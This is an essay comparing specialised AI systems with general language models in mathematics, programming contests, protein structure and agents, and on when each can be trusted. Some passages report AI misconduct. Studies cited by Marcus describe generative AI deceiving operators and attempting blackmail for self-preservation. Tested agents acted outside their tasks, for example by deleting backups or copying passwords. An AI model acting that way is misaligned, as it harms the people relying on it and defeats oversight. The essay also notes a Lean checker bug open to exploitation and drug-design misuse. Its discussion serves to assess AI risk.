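For example, if a mathematician wants the largest possible network of points with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the network it builds has the property, and returns the number of points as the score. The system discards the language model's bad ideas because they score low. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model producing the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

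This loop stores its progress in the database of programs and does not change the language model's parameters, so the same system can work on a new problem once somebody writes an evaluator for it. The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional, better ones.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. The researchers excluded tasks that need manual experiments, because no program could score the results. AlphaEvolve is therefore general only across problems whose solutions a program can score, and AlphaGo's method had the same limit.

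### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* comes close to a direct test of specialisation because it compares three related OpenAI systems: o1, o1-ioi and o3. The o1-ioi system is o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming and a strategy that people designed for the IOI, while o3 is a later general model without such a strategy.

The IOI has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It ran them on test inputs it had also written, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs. For o3, OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

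| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

Choosing o1-ioi's submissions at random would have earned about 156 points, and the hand-built strategy added nearly 60, against a gold-medal threshold of about 360. Specialising also raised the same underlying model's Codeforces rating by 541 points. But o3 did better still, and it had learned its own way to check its programs. Before submitting a fast program, it sometimes wrote a slow, simple one that was easy to get right and compared the two programs' answers.

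The comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. OpenAI also trained o3 on newer data and tested it after the contest, but checked that the data did not include the contest problems. The results suggest that specialising improves a given model, but that a better general model can soon make the specialised version obsolete. o3 also improved on work outside contests. It scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and used no contest strategy to do so.

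Researchers still used hand-built strategies after o3. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached the gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

In 2026, Ficek and colleagues went further with a specialised system. They trained the general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on programming solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. At IOI 2026, the system worked in five rounds. In each round it wrote 200 programs per problem, or 1,000 in the last, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial. It kept to the contestants' time limits but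 had more computing power, using up to 760 graphics chips at once.

Feedback from the judges raised scores more than the specialised training did. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the specialised model, trained on DeepSeek's solutions rather than GLM-5.2's, rose from 344 points after one round to 502 after five. With one attempt per problem and no feedback, specialised training raised the score only from 45.5% to 50.7%. Training on GLM-5.2's solutions raised it to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own 66.0%. Ficek and colleagues report the feedback procedure only for their own models, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 would have done as well in the contest with the same feedback.

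### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the best-known mathematics contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry problems. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants managed.

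People translated the problems into formal language before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 started. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for one of its problems. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and trained on its proofs of them. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

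A year later, general models did better. OpenAI reports that a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 out of 42 at IMO 2025, enough for a gold medal. MiniMax's *MaxProof* notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold-medal level. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and human graders marked them, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean.

This comparison also did not hold cost equal, and the problems were different, but it removes one reason to expect specialised systems to win. In 2024 Google DeepMind warned that systems working in natural language could produce plausible but incorrect steps. By 2025 such systems could still make mistakes, but few enough to achieve gold-medal scores.

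In 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M3 model had passed the gold-medal threshold on problems from the IMO 2025 and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. M3 used MaxProof, which adds a trained verifier and an evolutionary search to the model. The verifier is a language model, so unlike Lean it can accept an incorrect proof.

### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication allows a longer comparison, because both companies have worked on it. The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81. The smallest possible exponent is called ω (omega). It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it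 to be exactly 2.

AlphaTensor turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a single-player game. Fawzi and colleagues represented matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, called a tensor. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the tensor. The game ends when only zeros remain. Each move loses one point, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. Any finished game gives a correct method, because the subtracted contributions add up to the original tensor.

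In 2022 AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. AlphaTensor's method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind had not designed specifically for matrices, found a method for complex numbers that uses 48. It evolved a search program rather than playing a game as AlphaTensor had. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes and surpassed AlphaTensor's results.

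In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026. The earlier bound came from a large numerical optimisation problem. They designed a better optimiser and used AlphaEvolve to refine it. AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of this small improvement.

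Two months later, an unreleased OpenAI model lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 750 times larger. With this exponent, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's method. OpenAI's proof showed that such methods exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit construction that combines many polynomial multiplications into fewer. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives one.

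On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the main idea. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist. The theorem about ω is formalised in Lean.

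AlphaTensor could not have produced this result, however long it trained, because its games can show that 47 multiplications are enough but not that 46 are too few. The same applies to AlphaEvolve when it searches for better methods. Proving a limit required combining ideas about tensors, sorting and geometry, so the more general system gave the more precise answer here.

The systems worked on different tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank them. AlphaTensor searched for methods that computers could use on matrices of practical sizes, while OpenAI's result concerns ω, which describes what happens as matrices grow without limit. According to Maier, OpenAI's result will not change practical computing.

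### Other proofs of 2026

Another success came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. OpenAI explains that Erdős expected the maximum to grow only barely faster than n, but the new construction beats this limit for infinitely many values of n. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot.

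At the end of July, OpenAI used an early version of Astra, a general model it released in September, on ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports that the company spent less than $2,000 on each solution and published Lean versions of the proofs. He points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. The results therefore show what the model can do at its best, but they can't be used to work out how often it succeeds.

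In October OpenAI released results on the Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and on local smoothing, which concerns how waves spread out. The results belong to the same collection of AI-generated mathematics as the matrix multiplication proof. According to Maier, they also came with partial machine-checked proofs.

Despite these proofs, a general model can still make mathematical errors. In October OpenAI withdrew three papers from the collection because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. The model can make many attempts and discard the failures, but only if something detects them. Much of the precision therefore comes from the checker, as it did in AlphaProof.

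### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems keep an advantage when a task needs an enormous number of quick, similar calculations. Chess is the clearest example, since the best general models are still far weaker than specialised engines. More training will probably narrow the gap, but examining positions by writing out a search in words will still take a lot of computation.

Weather forecasting adds the problem of output volume, even for a model that gets every number right. GraphCast, a specialised network that DeepMind published in 2023, predicts 227 quantities at each of about a million points around the globe, in steps of six hours. It produces a ten-day forecast, which has 40 steps, in less than a minute on one chip. If a language model wrote each of these numbers as a single token, the forecast would take about 9.4 billion tokens and cost about $94,000 at Gemini 4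 Argon's launch price.

Protein structure poses a similar problem, since the answer is a set of positions for thousands of atoms. AlphaFold has useful geometry built in. A general model could perhaps learn that geometry from enough data, but there is little reason to train it to when it can run AlphaFold and explain the result.

Adapting a method to one problem can also improve results. Sarah Dean reports improvements of 5–30% from specialised versions of AlphaGo's method in areas such as chip design and sorting. The more general MuZero approach improved memory allocation on chips by about 4%, and video compression by a similar amount. These were different problems with different starting points, so the figures do not measure the benefit of specialising. But even a few per cent can justify a separate system for a calculation that a company runs billions of times.

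The trade-off argument is most convincing as a claim about cost, because a specialised system is usually better value for a single well-defined task on a fixed budget. The most precise system available may still be a general one. In mathematics, where a general model can draw on many fields and a computer can check the result, general models gave the most precise answers of 2026.

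## What each kind of system can be trusted to do

General models wrote the proofs of 2026, but mathematicians can rely on many of them only because a separate program checked them. Most of what a language model writes comes without such a check, and a high average score is little help to somebody who cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones. Trust in a system is warranted if evidence about the task, the inputs and the consequences of error justifies relying on it. Five questions cover most of that evidence:

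1. Is the task fully specified? The rules of Go settle who has won, but no rules settle what counts as good career advice.
2. Does anyone know the error rate for the inputs that the system will actually meet? A rate from exam questions may not hold for a hospital's records.
3. Does the system signal its own errors?
4. Can a checker test the output without relying on the system?
5. What can the system do besides answer? A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, while a system that can delete files can do harm directly.

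A signal that an answer may be wrong can save a lot of checking. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. Without a signal, a user has to check all 1,000 to find the errors. If the system marks 100 answers as doubtful and 40 of the errors are among them, checking those 100 leaves only 10 errors.

The table applies the questions to five uses of AI.

| Use | Task fully specified? | Error rate known? | Signals its errors? | Can a checker test it? | What else can it do? |
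| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go program analysing a game | Yes | Very low in ordinary positions, unknown in strange ones | Poorly in strange positions | Partly, by playing on from the position | Nothing |
| AlphaFold 2 | Mostly, but it leaves out the protein's surroundings | Yes, for proteins like those in the tests | Usually | Yes, by a slow and costly experiment | Nothing |
| Chatbot answering a factual question | Often not | Rarely for the user's own questions | Unreliably | Sometimes, by consulting a source | Persuade the reader, and use any tools it has |
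| Language model writing a proof in Lean | Yes, once people confirm the formal statement | Matters little, because Lean rejects failed proofs | Lean does this instead | Yes, automatically | Run code on the computer that compiles the proof |
| Agent with computer access | Rarely | Not for a new environment | Unreliably | Partly, since tests may miss side effects | Anything its permissions allow |

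A player reviewing an ordinary game has good reason to trust a Go program. But its win-rate estimate is a poor warning of trouble in strange positions. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% while its opponent was setting up the ring attack.

A chatbot's factual answer deserves less trust than its fluent style suggests. Its error rate depends on the subject, and is likely to be high for arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training text. A user can reasonably rely on an answer when a mistake would do little harm, or when they can check it against a source. A medicine dose therefore needs checking, while a date for a pub quiz doesn't.

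### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold 2 gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT. The pLDDT estimates the lDDT, which measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction match those in the experimental structure. Part of the network learned to make this estimate during training, when the experimental structures were available for comparison.

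Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, tested the forecasts on 10,215 protein chains that had not been in the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

measured score = 0.967 × predicted score + 1.9

Amino acids with a predicted score of 90 had an average measured score of about 89, and those with a predicted score of 70 averaged about 70. Measured scores for individual amino acids varied much more. The correlation between the two scores was 0.73, so the predicted score explained only about half of the variation in the measured score (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

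Scores above 70 generally indicate a correct backbone. At scores above 90, the side chains, which branch off the backbone, also start in the right direction about 80% of the time. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues applied AlphaFold to almost every human protein, 58% of all amino acids scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90, whereas experiments had covered only 17%.

Many of AlphaFold's low confidence scores are useful because it tends to give them to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. An amino acid picked at random from such a stretch scores lower than one picked at random from a well-ordered region about 90% of the time.

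An independent comparison with experiments was less favourable. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, laid AlphaFold's predictions over published crystal structures and measured how far each amino acid was from its experimental position. For reference, they did the same with pairs of experimental structures of the same molecule in different crystals.

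| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error above 2 ångströms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same molecule in two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

Higher confidence went with smaller errors, but one in ten amino acids in the top band was still more than 2 ångströms out of place, which is more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The figures for the two lowest bands are rougher because each contained only about 2% of the amino acids.

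Errors of this size matter when a chemist wants to fit a drug into a pocket on the protein. The errors are not independent. Often a whole section of the protein has shifted, and a pocket inside that section can keep the right shape. If the errors were independent, and each of ten amino acids around the pocket had a 90% chance of being within 2 ångströms, all ten would be that close only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

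The confidence score is a poor guide to such shifts because it covers only local distances. Where the score was above 70, the predicted distance between two amino acids was typically off by 0.1 ångströms if they were close together and by 0.7 ångströms if they were about 50 ångströms apart. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, for the relative positions of distant parts of a protein.

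Terwilliger and colleagues also compared the side chains with 102 maps of electron density, which show where the atoms in a crystal are. Among amino acids with scores above 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and at least 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. The error rate was no lower among the 733 amino acids that researchers had singled out in their papers on these proteins, of which 53, or 7%, had side chains that contradicted the data.

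Some of these differences arise because AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, without the drugs, metal ions or chemical modifications that can change its shape. Newer systems include small molecules, but their success rates are still modest. According to *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, an essay on DeepMind's scientific work, Isomorphic Labs' drug-design system scores 50% on the hardest tests of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3.

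AlphaFold 2 can also give high confidence scores to physically implausible structures. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) describes two recurring errors: helices of 100 to 300 amino acids, often with sharp bends, and chains wound into long coils of flat strands. Both frequently score above 70. The paper also cites earlier work in which changing five amino acids, in ways that should matter little biologically, led to a drastically different prediction, often with similar confidence. A researcher who studies mutations therefore has reason to be careful, even if the original protein's predicted structure is accurate.

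To catch such cases, Sarti and Cazals built a second warning system. It counts the other amino acids within 10 ångströms of each one, then finds the 100 most similar patterns in a collection of plausible and implausible examples. If most of those 100 were implausible, it gives a low score. Some of the examples were mislabelled, so Sarti and Cazals could not measure the system's accuracy in the usual way. A low score is therefore better treated as a reason to recheck a prediction than as proof that it is wrong.

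Experiments are the real check on AlphaFold's predictions, and the predictions have made many of those experiments easier. X-ray data alone do not contain enough information to determine a structure, so crystallographers often start from an approximate model. This method usually fails if the model is too inaccurate. *AlphaFold two years on* reports a test on 215 structures for which the original researchers had probably been unable to use this method. With AlphaFold's predictions as the starting models, it worked for 208.

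Biologists can trust a high-confidence prediction of a protein's structure enough to compare proteins or plan an experiment. They should confirm the position of a side chain experimentally before they spend years developing a drug around it.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Nobody can personally verify every mathematical result they use, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Language models have made it worse by producing proofs much faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others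 depended on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Those three make up less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code. The actual error rate may be higher, because this figure includes only errors that somebody has found.

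It would be wrong to conclude that every paper with Lean code is correct. Lean certifies that a piece of code proves a particular formal statement, and the paper may claim something else. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recommends asking four questions about such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
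3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step?

The first question needs human judgement. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean might allow any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement would be false.

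Lean should reject any proof of that false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If a mistake in a definition means that no object can satisfy it, any claim about "all such objects" is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that mathematicians learn nothing from.

Some formal statements also take a lot of reading to check. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works.

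Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean checked the main result, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have thought so.

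Compiling can be difficult for practical reasons. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had run the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written Lean code can in theory delete files.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

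The release note, Lean (2026), explains that a malicious program could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar had found a different one in it, and a proof could in principle exploit both. Running several checkers makes a false proof much less likely to get through, unless the proof can exploit a bug in every one of them.

A much larger test came that November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after answering Buzzard's four questions:

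- The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

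The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which could not run malicious code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, or starting assumptions. This matters because a proof that adds a false axiom can prove anything. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Claude had helped to find the proof, so his checks alone would have been weaker evidence than checks by dozens of people with different tools.

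Certifying a proof as correct does not make it understandable. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On or shortly before the day the Lean proof was certified, a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared online. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to trust the Lean proof, which nobody had read, over Masullo's readable draft.

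### Agents that can act

An agent with computer access is a language model that can run commands, change files or send messages to reach a goal. A person who asks one to "tidy up the customer database" has not said which records matter, what to do with duplicates or whether the agent may contact customers. The agent has to decide these details itself and may get them wrong.

Test scores are only a rough guide to what an agent will do, because each company's computers contain different files, permissions and opportunities for mistakes. Agents under test in July 2026 acted outside the tasks their developers had set. A checker may miss this kind of failure. If an agent repairs a program, automatic tests can confirm that the program now works, but they will not show that the agent also deleted a backup or copied a password.

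Users can make up for some of this by restricting what the agent can do. An agent that works on a copy of the database, has no internet access and needs a person's approval before it replaces the original may still do the job badly, but its mistakes will be easier to undo. However, an agent that needs approval for every step saves much less time.

### The case for specialised systems as the safer path

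Some people conclude that developers should build fewer general systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made this case in the New York Times. In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he pointed to studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or tried to blackmail people to preserve itself. He argued that AlphaFold and Waymo's self-driving cars "won't misbehave that way" because they operate within much narrower limits.

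Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate services, each with a limited task, could together provide everything people want from a superintelligent machine. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. He called this "comprehensive AI services" and argued that it would not require a single agent with broad goals of its own.

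In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wanted governments to prevent companies from building such systems and to encourage powerful tools that stay under human control.

Hassabis has expressed some sympathy for this path. He told the interviewer Cleo Abram in *the hardest problem ai ever solved with google deepmind ceo* that language models became consumer products sooner than he wanted. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes him as saying that, given the choice, he would have kept them in the laboratory and "done more things like AlphaFold", perhaps even found a cure for cancer. But he was still describing a route to AGI, though a slower one, with scientists cooperating as they do at the physics laboratory CERN.

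The case for specialised systems rests on three premises:

1. A specialised system can fail only within its domain.
2. Its failures are easier to find.
3. Specialised systems can provide most of the benefits of AI.

The first premise is largely true of what a system does by itself. AlphaFold, for example, cannot blackmail anybody. But failures within a domain can still be serious, since a self-driving car can kill somebody. People can also misuse a specialised system's output. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers changed a drug-design program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons.

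They made none of the molecules, and a design on a computer is far from being a weapon. But the program stayed within chemistry, so its narrowness did not protect against a user with bad intentions. This example does not refute Marcus's argument, which concerns systems that misbehave on their own.

Go programs are the main counterexample to the second premise. People used KataGo for years before anyone exploited its weakness against rings of stones, and three kinds of defence then failed to stop new attacks. AlphaFold's errors have also taken time to document. Sarti and Cazals wrote five years after its release that reports of incorrect predictions had "remained anecdotal".

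Even so, both cases support a weaker version of the premise. Failures of specialised systems are easier to find than those of general models, though they can still go unnoticed for years. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so researchers could train an attacker and count its wins. Experimenters can compare a predicted protein structure with the real one. Nobody can list all the tasks that people give a general model, let alone test it on each of them.

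AlphaFold is the best evidence for the third premise. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used its predictions. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral observer, since he leads research teams working on AI and science. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* adds that training AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million, compared with an estimated $78 million for GPT-4, but its own figures for the chips and their price multiply to nearly $1.1 million. Neither figure for AlphaFold 2 includes salaries, failed attempts or the decades of experiments that produced the training data.

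The essay concludes that chatbots diverted talent and computing power from science. It rejects the reply that money from chatbots pays for scientific research, because DeepMind already had Google's advertising revenue. But AlphaEvolve, one of the essay's own examples of DeepMind's scientific success, relies on Gemini models to suggest programs. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also came from general models. Specialised systems alone would therefore not have produced some of the most important scientific results so far, or provided most of the help with writing and programming that people now get from AI.

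Users also may not choose the safer system. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that an AI that only gives advice will lose out to one that can act. Having a person read and approve every recommendation slows the system down, so a company that lets its AI trade shares or repair servers directly will have an advantage over one that doesn't. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem.

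The spread of coding agents fits this prediction. Drexler's services might slow the trend if each one were better or cheaper than a general agent at its own task. But a customer with a large project would still want something to choose the services, pass work between them and deal with problems. A person would be slow at this, and if an AI did it, the arrangement would begin to resemble the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

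Another option is to restrict what a system can do but leave its knowledge broad. According to Manyika, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but not pursue goals. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, also favours systems that do not act as agents. This approach would keep many of the scientific benefits of general models and remove the most direct way for them to cause harm. It would not stop people from misusing the answers, and it faces the same commercial pressure that Gwern described. Aguirre proposes regulation to counter that pressure, since a company that gives up agents voluntarily may lose customers to one that does not.
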